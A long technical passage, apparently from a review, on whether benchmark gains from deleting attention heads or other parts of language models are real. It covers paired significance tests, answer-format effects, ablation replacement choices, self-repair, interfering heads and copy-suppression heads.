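Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version of the paired test to detect damage from compression, and the same arithmetic applies to gains. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions overstates the uncertainty, by a factor of about 2.2 when accuracy is near 50% and 10% of results flip. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

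Applying the test to a published gain requires the number of flips, which can't be worked out from accuracies alone. SmolLM3 gained 1.6 points on MBPP's 500 problems, a net gain of 8 problems. It gained only 1.29 points on HellaSwag, but that benchmark had 10,042 questions, so the net gain was about 130 questions.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) provides measured flip rates for HellaSwag from 23 comparisons between an original model and a compressed version. The flip rate was 3.1% at the lower quartile, 4.5% at the median and 9.9% at the upper quartile. Those models were compressed by reducing numerical precision rather than by removing heads, so the rates are only a guide. The paper gives no flip rate for MBPP, so the MBPP rates below are assumptions. The last column gives the probability of an imbalance at least this large, in either direction, if the deletion had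 no real effect.

| Gain | Assumed flips | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, +8 of 500 | 10 (2%) | 9 | 1 | 2% |
| MBPP, +8 of 500 | 24 (4.8%) | 16 | 8 | 15% |
| MBPP, +8 of 500 | 50 (10%) | 29 | 21 | 32% |
| HellaSwag, +130 of 10,042 | 312 (3.1%) | 221 | 91 | under 0.000001% |
| HellaSwag, +130 of 10,042 | 452 (4.5%) | 291 | 161 | under 0.000001% |
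| HellaSwag, +130 of 10,042 | 994 (9.9%) | 562 | 432 | 0.004% |

The HellaSwag gain is almost certainly real. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if about 44% of the results had flipped. The MBPP gain passes the usual 5% threshold only if no more than 12 of the 500 results flipped, a very low rate of 2.4%. Kübler and colleagues saw flip rates of 1.3% to 2.8% when they ran an unaltered model a second time, or ran it on different software or hardware. Results can vary this way because computers round off long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. On one reasoning test, a change of hardware alone raised the model's score by 0.53 points.

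Testing whether SmolLM3's 13-point gain in arithmetic was luck requires no assumption about how many answers flipped. The intact model got 296 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so at most 296 answers could have flipped to right. Since the net gain was 131, at most 165 could have flipped to wrong. Even with the maximum of 461 flips, $z$ would be 6.1, so the gain was not luck, though the test doesn't show what caused it.

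Counting flips is also useful when accuracy hasn't changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced this count as a measure of compression damage, after finding that models whose accuracy had changed by 2 points or less often had flips on at least 5% of questions. Of the 1,707 comparisons in Singh's full collection, 145 had exactly the same accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 answers on a 198-question test went from right to wrong and 34 went from wrong to right.

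### Gains from the format of the answer

A gain can be statistically real and recur on new questions even if the model is no better at working out answers. The score also depends on whether the model puts its answer into words, finishes before it reaches a length limit, and uses a form that the scoring program recognises. A deletion that changes any of these can change the score.

The way a test extracts a model's answer can greatly change the score. In many tests, the model writes freely, and then a short program called a filter looks for the final answer in the text. A strict filter might accept a number only after a set phrase, while a looser one takes the last number it finds. Singh used two filters to score the same set of outputs from one model on the GSM8K word problems, and got 23.2% with one and 56.6% with the other.

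That 33-point difference is larger than most of the gains researchers have obtained by deleting part of a model. If an intact model often solves the problem but words the answer in a way the filter misses, a deletion that happens to change the wording could raise the score by that much.

Length limits have a similar effect. A reasoning model that rechecks its work may reach the limit before it gives a final answer, and it gets no credit for a correct value that appears earlier in its output. Deleting a part that prolongs the checking would raise the score on such questions, but it might also remove checks that catch mistakes on other questions.

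On multiple-choice tests, a model may favor a letter or position regardless of the option's content. Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, studied an extreme case in GPT-2, a family of models from 2019. On five sets of questions in which the correct answer was never A, the second-largest model chose A between 97.6% and 100% of the time. Li and Gao traced part of this to single neurons. One neuron in a late layer adds a vector that raises the logits of "A", "An" and similar tokens. Editing such vectors raised accuracy.

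They changed the neurons' vectors without deleting the neurons, but *SCOPE* (2025) describes another method that did remove the internal units responsible for option bias. Either way, a gain may mean little, because on a test where A is never correct, lowering the logit of A can only help, even if the model understands none of the questions.

Newer systems show milder versions of the same bias. In *PageRecall* (2026), a question-answering system chose D on 22 of 50 questions, although the correct letters were spread roughly evenly. Its developers asked each question again with the options reordered and took a majority vote. Four answers changed, all from wrong to right, and accuracy rose from 84% to 92% with no change to the model. Four changes in one direction are weak evidence by McNemar's test, and *PageRecall* notes that the sample is small. A deletion that weakened the preference for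 D could produce the same eight-point gain.

These examples show that answer format can produce gains as large as the published ones, but not that it caused those gains. The closest evidence about deletion comes from a study of losses in accuracy. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) set half the weights of Qwen3-8B to zero and tested it on factual questions in several languages. When the model had to write the answer, its accuracy fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. When they instead compared the probabilities it gave to four options, accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 86.8%.

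Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that the pruned model could no longer answer in writing but still got right as multiple choice. The first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth among all possible next tokens. When ten answers were randomly sampled per question, at least one was correct 57.0% of the time before pruning and 56.3% after it. Pruning had mostly pushed correct answers out of first place without removing them from the model. Adding one worked example to the prompt reversed much of the loss. For Swahili, it cut the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 points to 5.5.

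If the correct answer ranks second in the intact model, a deletion that makes the top answer slightly less likely could turn a wrong answer into a right one. Users would benefit, since they see only what the model writes. But a prompt might produce the same gain without deleting anything. A small change in ranking may explain why deleting layer 3 helped Llama 3.1 8B with hard word problems, since worked examples in the prompt helped the intact model just as much.

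One way to separate ability from format is to test models without requiring them to write out a solution. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) gave models simple calculations and measured the probability of the correct token immediately after "Answer:". Removing layers near the middle lowered that probability a lot, so those models had lost some ability to calculate, not just the ability to write out a solution. A gain that also appears in this kind of test is harder to attribute to format, although a general preference for certain tokens could still affect it.

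### What replaces the deleted part

Some of the effect of a deletion comes from the value that takes the component's place. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama measured this in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* by replacing a random half of the individual numbers that Mistral 7B's attention heads compute, in several different ways. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time.

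| Replacement | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common value | 51.3% |
| Mean | 49.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% |
| Values from other, random text | 17.9% to 27.0% |

The choice of replacement alone changed accuracy by up to 33 points. The three constant values gave similar results here because most of these numbers are usually close to zero. Real values from unrelated text did far more harm than any constant.

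*Optimal ablation for interpretability* offers an explanation. Replacing a component's output can do harm in two ways. It removes information about the current input, which the paper calls deletion, and it may insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. Later layers may treat the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, the paper replaces the output of component $c$ with the constant that does the least damage:

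$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\bigl(M_{c\leftarrow a}(x),\, M(x)\bigr)$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction for input $x$, $M_{c\leftarrow a}(x)$ is the prediction with the component's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. There is no formula for $a^*$. The search starts from the mean and adjusts the constant step by step to reduce the loss.

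The paper compared the methods on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which the model must work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of that from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. So about nine tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from replacing its output with zero rather than from the missing information.

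That comparison measures loss as distance from the intact model's own predictions, so it doesn't directly measure gains. But the choice of replacement can create gains too. Suppose a head adds the same vector on every question, and the vector happens to favour the letter D. Zero ablation removes the vector and may raise accuracy, while mean ablation leaves it in place and changes nothing. A gain that appears under zero ablation but disappears under mean ablation therefore comes from removing the head's constant output, not the part that varies with the question. Nguyen and colleagues used only zero ablation, so their results can't show which part was responsible. The gain is real in both cases for someone who wants to remove the head permanently, since a missing head contributes zero. But the explanation differs, and possibly the remedy, because a constant output could be corrected by subtracting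 it and leaving the rest of the head's output alone.

### Self-repair

When a component is deleted, later components often make up for part of the loss by changing their outputs, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads in several model families, including GPT-2, Pythia and the first Llama.

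They started from a head's direct effect, meaning the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing later in the network reacted, removing the head would lower that logit by exactly its direct effect. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change and this prediction:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This offsets 60% of the head's lost contribution.

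Part of the effect comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream, which involves no heads or neurons at all. The model divides the stream by its size, $S$, before computing the logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks everything else less. For a head whose output no later component uses,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Bigl(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Bigr)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

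where $S'$ is the size after the removal. Take a correct token with a logit of 15 and a head with a direct effect of 0.5. If the removal makes the stream 2% smaller, the first term adds about 0.3 and the second subtracts about 0.5, so the logit falls by only 0.2. If the stream shrinks by 5%, the logit goes up, although the head was helping.

Rushing and Nanda observed that zero ablation in a small Pythia model can raise the correct token's logit through rescaling. This doesn't make the answer more accurate, because the rescaling multiplies the logits of rival tokens by the same factor. In many layers, rescaling made up for about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average, a figure they describe as a rough guide.

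Another part of the repair comes from later neurons that normally cancel some of what the head adds. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. (Some attention heads do the same, and a later section covers them.) A few neurons account for much of this effect on any given token, but they are rarely the same ones from token to token. When one head was removed, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

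Self-repair is usually partial, and it varies so much from one token to the next that no fixed correction would work. Ablation therefore understates the contribution of heads that later components can replace, and it can rank heads in the wrong order because it understates some more than others. Rushing and Nanda think that the most important heads will usually still stand out, but that borderline ones may end up on the wrong side of a cut-off. Self-repair can also hide harmful heads, because removing a head brings little gain if later components already offset most of its damage. On some tokens the compensation is larger than the loss, and the model does better without a head that was contributing to the right answer.

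Compensation also makes it risky to predict the effect of deleting several parts from the effects of deleting each one alone. If either of two heads can perform the same function, deleting one barely lowers the score, but deleting both may lower it a lot.

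## Parts that help one task and hurt another

A deleted part may have hurt performance on one task because of what it did for another, which is called interference. For example, an attention head that responds to a pattern in Swahili grammar may add noise when the text is Chinese.

A head interferes when it helps one task and hurts another, which is different from being redundant or useless. Two heads are redundant if either can do the job alone, and a useless head contributes nothing to any task. The table shows how deleting each kind affects two tasks.

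| Part | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Useless | No change | No change |
| Redundant | No change, unless its duplicate goes too | No change, unless its duplicate goes too |
| Interfering | Gain | Loss |
| Simply harmful | Gain | No change, or a gain |

An experiment that measures only task A can't distinguish an interfering part from one that is simply harmful. Deleting a harmful part costs nothing, but deleting an interfering part makes task B worse. (A gain can also come from deleting a head that holds back the right answer to limit overconfidence, which the next section covers.)

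### Sorting heads with gates

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) sorted all the heads of a model at once. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0, which deletes the head, and 1, which leaves it unchanged. They freeze the model's weights and train only the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible. Training moves the gates toward 1 for heads that help and toward 0 for heads that do harm.

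A head with no effect is a problem for this method, because nothing moves its gate and its final value means little. Nam and colleagues therefore add a small push on every gate and minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)}\ln P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{h}\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the correct text, and $\sigma^{-1}(G_h)$ is a number that rises as the gate of head $h$ nears 1 and falls as it nears 0. They first train the gates with no push ($\lambda=0$). From that starting point they train them twice more, once with a push towards 1, which gives the gates $G^+$, and once with a push towards 0, which gives $G^-$.

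| Role of the head | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A head whose gate ends at 0.95 under a push towards 1 and at 0.05 under a push towards 0 has an irrelevance score of 0.90, because the gate followed the push both times. A head whose gate falls to 0.1 despite a push towards 1 has an interference score of 0.9.

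The researchers applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics, syntax and common-sense questions. As a check, they switched off heads in order of their interference scores. The correct text became more probable until no interfering heads were left.

Nam and colleagues trained the gates ten times for each model and task, with different random seeds, and the results varied a lot. Depending on the model and task, between 0% and 1.3% of heads had an interference score of at least 0.5 in all ten runs, while between 14% and 59% did in at least one. For the 3-billion-parameter base model on mathematics, about nine of the 672 heads reached that score in all ten runs and about 93 did in at least one. They conclude that a head can help or interfere depending on which other heads are active. A list of harmful heads may therefore stop being accurate once someone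 deletes a few of them.

"Interfering" has a narrower meaning here than in the table of parts above. The gates show that a head harms the task at hand, but they don't show whether it helps with any other task.

A variant of the method trains one set of gates to preserve performance on one task and destroy it on another. In one experiment, the model kept its ability to work out a task from ten examples but lost its ability to follow a written instruction accompanied by a single example. Its accuracy at turning singular nouns into plurals, a task not used to train the gates, fell from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave ten examples, and from 98% to 0% when it gave the instruction. A benchmark made up of ten-example prompts would have shown only the six-point loss.

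### A compromise between two tasks

Nguyen and colleagues show how training can produce an interfering head, using a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Let $U$, $V$ and $W$ be random numbers, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model learns two tasks:

- Task A has the input $(U, V, 0)$ and the correct answer $bV$.
- Task B has the input $(U, 0, W)$ and the correct answer $aU + cW$.

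Both inputs contain $U$, but only task B needs it. The model has one attention layer with three heads, and its prediction works out to $w_0x_0+w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the three input numbers. The coefficient $w_0$ therefore multiplies $U$ in both tasks. Task A needs it to be 0, and task B needs it to be $a$. The average squared errors are

$$R_A = w_0^2+(w_1-b)^2,\qquad R_B=(w_0-a)^2+(w_2-c)^2$$

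and training minimises the joint loss $\frac14(R_A+R_B)$.

If $a=2$ and $b=c=1$, the model can set $w_1$ and $w_2$ to exactly 1, which leaves $w_0^2+(w_0-2)^2$ to minimize. The minimum is at $w_0=1$, halfway between the best value for task A, 0, and the best value for task B, 2. When $U$, $V$ and $W$ are all 1, the correct answers are 1 for task A and 3 for task B, but the model outputs 2 for both.

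Deleting a head that carries all of $w_0$ and nothing else makes the model answer 1 on both tasks. This is correct for task A but too low by 2 for task B.

| | Error on task A | Error on task B | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Without the head that carries $U$ | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Task A is now perfect, but task B has lost three times as much as task A gained. Before the deletion, the model had reached the lowest joint loss available to it, so it was not badly trained. The calculation covers every possible input and the answers contain no noise, so the model had not overfitted either.

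### Why one head carries the conflict

This example assumes that one head carries the whole coefficient on $U$. The joint loss doesn't require that, because it depends only on each coefficient's total across the three heads. If each head carried a third of every coefficient, deleting one would also remove a third of the useful contribution from $V$, and task A's error would fall only to 5/9.

Under the paper's localisation theorem, training puts each coefficient almost entirely in one head if the weights start small and random. A head's coefficient for a given input is roughly the product of four trained weights, so its slope with respect to each weight is roughly the product of the other three. If one head's four weights all start at 0.01 and another's all start at 0.02, the second head's weights grow eight times as fast at first, and its lead widens. Growth in every head slows as the total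 coefficient approaches its target, so once the leading head has brought the total close, the other heads almost stop growing while their coefficients are still tiny.

Each coefficient is equally likely to end up in any of the three heads, independently of the others. The result in the table requires the head with $U$ to contain neither $V$ nor $W$. Each of those two has a 2/3 probability of being in a different head from $U$, so the probability that both are is 4/9. Task A doesn't use $W$, so deleting the head with $U$ makes task A perfect whenever $V$ is in another head, which has a probability of 2/3. If the deleted head also contains $W$, the deletion hurts task B more.

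Nguyen and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation for the gains in real language models. Their simplified model receives its three features ready-made and can't combine them, whereas a real transformer learns its own features over dozens of layers.

The conflict also depends on the model being so simple. The third input number is 0 in task A and never 0 in task B, so the input identifies the task. A model that could multiply its inputs could compute $bV + aUW^2 + cW$ and make no errors. Real language models can often distinguish arithmetic from questions about a passage by the prompt, and then they don't need a single computation that trades one task off against the other.

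A network trained on two conflicting rules may learn a compromise between them. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on a mixture of ordinary addition and addition with answers that were two too high. Five examples in each prompt showed which rule applied. The network answered only 16.0% of the ordinary sums and 10.6% of the plus-two sums correctly, but it scored 75.7% on sums with answers one too high, which it had never seen in training. The researchers think it had averaged the two rules. This was a small preliminary experiment, and they deleted no heads from the network, so it doesn't show whether the two rules conflicted within a single head.

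If deleting heads raised SmolLM3's arithmetic score by 13 points because it removed interference, the same deletion should make the model worse at something else. The evidence for interference in real models comes from narrower studies, mostly of models released before 2024.

### Heads that serve one language

When developers add more languages to a multilingual model without making it larger, it eventually gets worse at all of them. Researchers usually blamed competition between languages for limited capacity, and added parameters to fix it. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) suspected that attention heads specialised in one language add noise to others, so they tried removing those heads.

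They used XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, and fine-tuned it in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 15 languages, they estimated every head's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

$$\varphi_h=\text{average over sets } A \text{ of } \bigl[V(A\cup\{h\})-V(A)\bigr]$$

$A$ is a set of other heads left switched on, and $V(A)$ is the model's accuracy with only those heads. A negative value means adding head $h$ lowers accuracy on average. The value is averaged over many sets because a head's effect depends on which others are active. Trying every set was impossible, so the researchers sampled sets at random and measured accuracy on 512 questions per language. Even so, the calculation took several days on one graphics processor.

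Head 5 of layer 6 had a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In one Swahili example, it linked the endings of two different verb forms that both mean "I live". Held and Yang suggest that it detects a pattern that is occasionally useful in Swahili but mostly adds noise in the other languages.

They then removed every head with a clearly negative value for a given language, four to nine heads each time. Accuracy on separate test questions rose by 1.59 points on average. The largest gain was 3.78 points, in Chinese, and the smallest was 0.37, in Swahili. Removing the same number of heads at random lowered accuracy in nearly every language.

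The heads removed for being harmful in English included head 5 of layer 6, so Swahili accuracy should have dropped if that head helped Swahili. It fell only from 63.4% to 63.3%, a difference well within chance. The gains in other languages are well supported, but the evidence that this head helps Swahili is much weaker. The head may be closer to a simply harmful one than to an interfering one.

The same method gave a more striking result on a second task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Removing 18 heads chosen this way raised Chinese accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. However, removing 18 heads at random raised it to 55.3%, so about two fifths of the gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads. In English, no head had a negative value on this task, so an English-only search would have found nothing to remove.

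### Heads for memory and heads for the prompt

A language model can answer from what it learned in training or from what the prompt says, and sometimes the two disagree. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied prompts like "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They used only countries whose capitals the model knew. In the middle and later layers they found attention heads they called "memory heads", which push the model towards answering Paris, and others they called "context heads", which push it towards Rome.

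To find context heads, they ran the model on the original prompt and again with the false capital replaced by a placeholder. They then reran the original prompt, replacing one head's output at a time with its output from the placeholder run and keeping the other heads' outputs fixed. If this made Rome less likely relative to Paris, the head had been making the model more likely to follow the prompt. They used a similar procedure for memory heads.

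When heads that favored the prompt were zeroed, eight models released between 2019 and 2023 answered from memory 93.7% of the time on average, up from 49.7%. Zeroing heads that favored memory raised the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Zeroing heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked on questions about official languages, countries and continents, though often less strongly.

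Whether a head helps or hurts depends on the prompt. Memory heads cause errors when the prompt corrects something outdated, and context heads cause errors when the prompt contains a falsehood. In GPT-J, zeroing the heads that opposed the prompt cut the share of answers from memory from 37.5% to 0.2%. This would be a large gain on a test of whether the model follows its prompt. But every prompt in this experiment was false, so if the same prompts were used to test geography, the deletion would greatly lower the model's score.

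Jin and colleagues also tested 1,000 real questions, each with five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. Removing heads improved the models' ability to give the correct answer by an average of 6.2%. The gain is useful when the passages are reliable, but the researchers didn't test what happens when someone plants a false passage. They acknowledge that the heads may have other functions and that they hadn't explored how removing heads affects the model's original abilities.

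A written instruction sometimes worked about as well as deletion. Telling Llama 2 7B to answer from the prompt raised the share of such answers from 53.7% to 96.6%, compared with 97.4% for deletion. But telling it to answer from memory reduced the share of those answers from 46.3% to 36.0%, while deletion raised it to 98.1%.

### Heads that copy false examples

Prompts often include a few solved examples to show the model what to do. If the examples are wrong, the model tends to repeat the mistakes. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) traced part of this tendency to a few attention heads.

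Researchers gave models texts to classify, such as news stories to sort by topic, with up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt. The labels in a prompt were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, so that every sports story might be labelled "business". The researchers also read the model's prediction after each layer, as the developers of TALE later did. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and false examples. From the middle of the network on, it rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. With false examples, the model's prediction was often right halfway through the network and then changed to a wrong one in later layers.

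Attention heads were mainly responsible. The table gives GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 datasets, adjusted for its bias towards particular labels.

| Zeroed after layer 16 | False examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| All attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Halawi and colleagues then looked for individual heads that copy false labels, which they call false induction heads. An ordinary induction head continues a repeated sequence. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, the head makes "B" more likely after the next "A". A false induction head attends to the labels of earlier examples from the same category as the new text and makes those labels more likely. For instance, if the prompt labels "tomato" and "garlic" as "sport", the head makes "sport" more likely for "beet".

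The researchers scored each head for this pattern of attention on a toy dataset of plants, sports and animals. They zeroed the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, and tested the model on the 14 real datasets. This shrank the gap in accuracy between correct and false examples by 38.9% on average, while zeroing five random heads made little difference. On the toy dataset, the five highest-scoring heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's.

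The drop in accuracy with correct examples appeared small, at about 1.3 points on average, though it was 6 points on Ethos, a hate speech dataset. A reader could easily conclude from these results that the heads mainly do harm and that deleting them makes a model more truthful.

### Similar heads on new tasks

A model also learns an unfamiliar rule from a prompt by following examples that contradict what it already knows. Ye and colleagues studied this with "off-by-one addition". The prompt gives examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model should answer 7 to "3+3=". The 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 got 86% of these problems right after 16 examples.

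They traced the extra 1 through the network by swapping parts of its computation between off-by-one prompts and ordinary ones. They propose that three groups of heads work together:

- At each example's answer, heads that look back at the preceding equals sign register that the answer is not the expected sum.
- At the final equals sign, "function induction" heads look back at those answers and shift the model's prediction up by 1.
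- In the last two layers, other heads help settle the choice between the ordinary sum and the shifted one.

Each of the six main function induction heads supplies a different part of the shift. For example, one raises the score of the number one higher than the ordinary sum, and another raises the scores of all larger digits.

Switching off these six heads reduced accuracy on off-by-one addition from 86% to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Zero ablation and mean ablation both produced this result, while switching off six random heads had little effect. If a test treated the off-by-one examples as mistakes and the ordinary sum as the right answer, the same deletion would have raised the score from at most 14% to 100%.

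The heads also helped with tasks other than this artificial puzzle. Switching off the six heads reduced Gemma's accuracy to 36% on a cipher that shifts each letter two places along the alphabet, and to 12% on multiple-choice questions where it had to answer with the letter after the correct one. Switching off three weaker heads as well reduced both accuracies to about zero.

In base-8 addition, where 8 is written as 10, deleting the six heads raises Gemma's accuracy on some sums and lowers it on others. Gemma seems to compute the ordinary base-10 sum and then adjust it, and without the six heads it never makes the adjustment. The table gives its accuracy on three kinds of two-digit sums, after 32 examples.

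| Base-8 sum | Adjustment needed | Intact | Without the six heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 = 76 | None | 93% | 100% |
| 13 + 35 = 50 | Both digits | 16% | 0% |
| 25 + 16 = 43 | Last digit only | 14% | 0% |

A test with only sums like the first would show a seven-point gain, but it would not reveal that the model had lost its limited ability to do the other two kinds.

Ye and colleagues warn that zeroing false induction heads or function induction heads to make a model more truthful may also damage useful abilities, citing the cipher and base-8 addition as evidence. They did not show that the same head both makes a model less truthful and supports these abilities, since Halawi and colleagues had found their five heads in GPT-J and Ye and colleagues studied four other models. But both kinds of head attend to the answers in earlier examples and push the model away from the answer it would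 otherwise give. This is harmful when the examples contain mistakes, but useful when their writer wants the model to follow an unusual rule, such as a company's own categories for sorting mail.

Testing GPT-J with correct examples was a poor way to check whether the deletion had hurt its ability to learn a new rule from a prompt. Correct examples match the answers the model would tend to give anyway, so it can do well on the test even if it has lost much of that ability.

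## Parts that lower a model's confidence

Some parts of a language model lower the probability of whichever answer the rest of the model favours. Deleting such a part raises the score on a benchmark where the favoured answer is usually right, which makes the part look like a defect. On other text, the same part makes the model less confident in its mistakes.

### Heads that push against the right name

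The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how it finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", because John is the one giving. They scored the model by its logit for the right name minus its logit for the repeated name. Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

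To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced each head's direct contribution to the final logits, one head at a time, with its contribution on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Three heads attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Two others, head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11, attend to "Mary" and lower it. (Numbering starts at 0, so layers 10 and 11 are the last two.) Both heads lower the logit of nearly any name. When the researchers passed names through the heads' weights, the name was among the five most suppressed tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

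The table shows the logit difference after mean ablation of these heads. The figures come from a version of GPT-2 Small in which only the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues linked to the task worked normally, so the effect in the full model may differ.

| Heads removed | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| Head 10 of layer 11 | 3.13 |
| Head 7 of layer 10 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Removing both heads raises the difference from 3.10 to 4.07, an increase of 31%. A difference of 3.10 makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, and a difference of 4.07 makes it about 59 times.

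Removing the two heads separately gives gains of 0.03 and 0.17, which add up to only a fifth of the gain from removing both. With the layer 10 head in place, the preference for "Mary" has already weakened by layer 11, and the layer 11 head has little effect, but it lowers the difference by 0.80 once the layer 10 head is removed. The SmolLM3 search began with single heads, so it could have missed a pair like this.

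Wang and colleagues speculated that training had produced heads that work against the right answer because they help the model hedge, which lowers its log loss when it is wrong.

### Copy suppression

An explanation of what the layer 10 head does came from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*. They studied the head on ordinary web text as well as on the naming task, and found that most of what it does follows one pattern. Take the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

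1. Earlier layers predict "love", because words that have appeared once in a text often appear again.
2. Head 7 of layer 10 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head adds a vector to the stream that lowers the logit of "love". The probability of "war" goes up as a result.

The second step works because the residual stream already holds a provisional prediction at that point. The head compares this prediction with the tokens at earlier positions and attends most where they match. McDougall and colleagues checked this in the head's weights and found that, for 95.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, a stream that predicts the token matches that token better than any other. They also checked the third step and found that, for 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose logits fall most. Many of the exceptions are words such as "of" and "the". An earlier "the"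 hardly makes another one more likely, so there is little copying to suppress.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this pattern covers, the researchers built a restricted version of the head that could do nothing else. For each prediction, it kept only the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly. From each of those, it kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. Averages replaced everything else. They then compared the restricted head with mean ablation of the whole head:

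$$\text{share explained} = 1-\frac{D_{\text{restricted}}}{D_{\text{ablated}}},\qquad D=\sum_i \pi_i\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi'_i}$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the intact model's probability for token $i$, $\pi'_i$ is the altered model's, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The share averaged 76.9% over web text.

That figure depends on the measure. The restricted head reproduces 82% of the full head's average effect on log loss, but the share fell to 45% when the researchers measured the size of the effect on each prediction, regardless of whether it helped or hurt. Copy suppression is the head's main function by most of these measures, but it leaves much of the head's effect unexplained.

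### A head that helps on average and often hurts

Removing the head's direct contribution to the logits raises GPT-2 Small's log loss on web text by 0.0102, from about 3.03. This lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 1%. The effect is small, which is unsurprising for one head out of 144.

Half of the head's benefit comes from 5% of predictions. In a sample of those, 80% were clear cases of copy suppression. On the other 95%, the head hurts almost as often as it helps. Two other heads in GPT-2 Small raise the loss on most predictions but still lower it on average, because they occasionally lower it by a large amount.

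A benchmark can easily include only cases where such a head hurts performance. In the naming task, the right answer is always a name that has already appeared in the sentence. Some heads correctly copy "Mary", but the suppression head lowers the model's confidence in that name, just as it does with "love" in the other phrase. The test has no sentences where copying the predicted name would be a mistake, so it shows only the harm the head does.

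McDougall and colleagues also used the naming task to explain part of the compensation that follows a deletion. They ablated the three heads that copy the right name and measured how much each later component's contribution changed. The two suppression heads together accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they had less to suppress once the model predicted "Mary" less strongly.

A suppression head in another model family has the opposite effect on the same task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied three Pythia models, which have 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each, the head that contributes most to the right choice at the end of training attends to "John", the repeated name, and lowers its logit. Replacing that head's output with an average made the models worse:

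| Model | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy without the head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 2.66 | 78% |
| Pythia 410M | 1.76 | 90% |
| Pythia 1B | 1.59 | 99% |

Accuracy had been close to 100% in all three. Deleting a suppression head can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on which token the head suppresses. The direction of the effect can differ between two models even when they answer the same questions.

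### Why suppression heads form

McDougall and colleagues suggest three reasons why training might produce these heads. The heads may limit overconfidence, as Wang and colleagues had guessed. They may correct crude copying by earlier layers. Or they may offset a tendency to repeat the current token, a side effect of using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. GPT-2 shares a matrix in this way, but suppression heads also appear in models that don't, so the third reason can't fully explain them.

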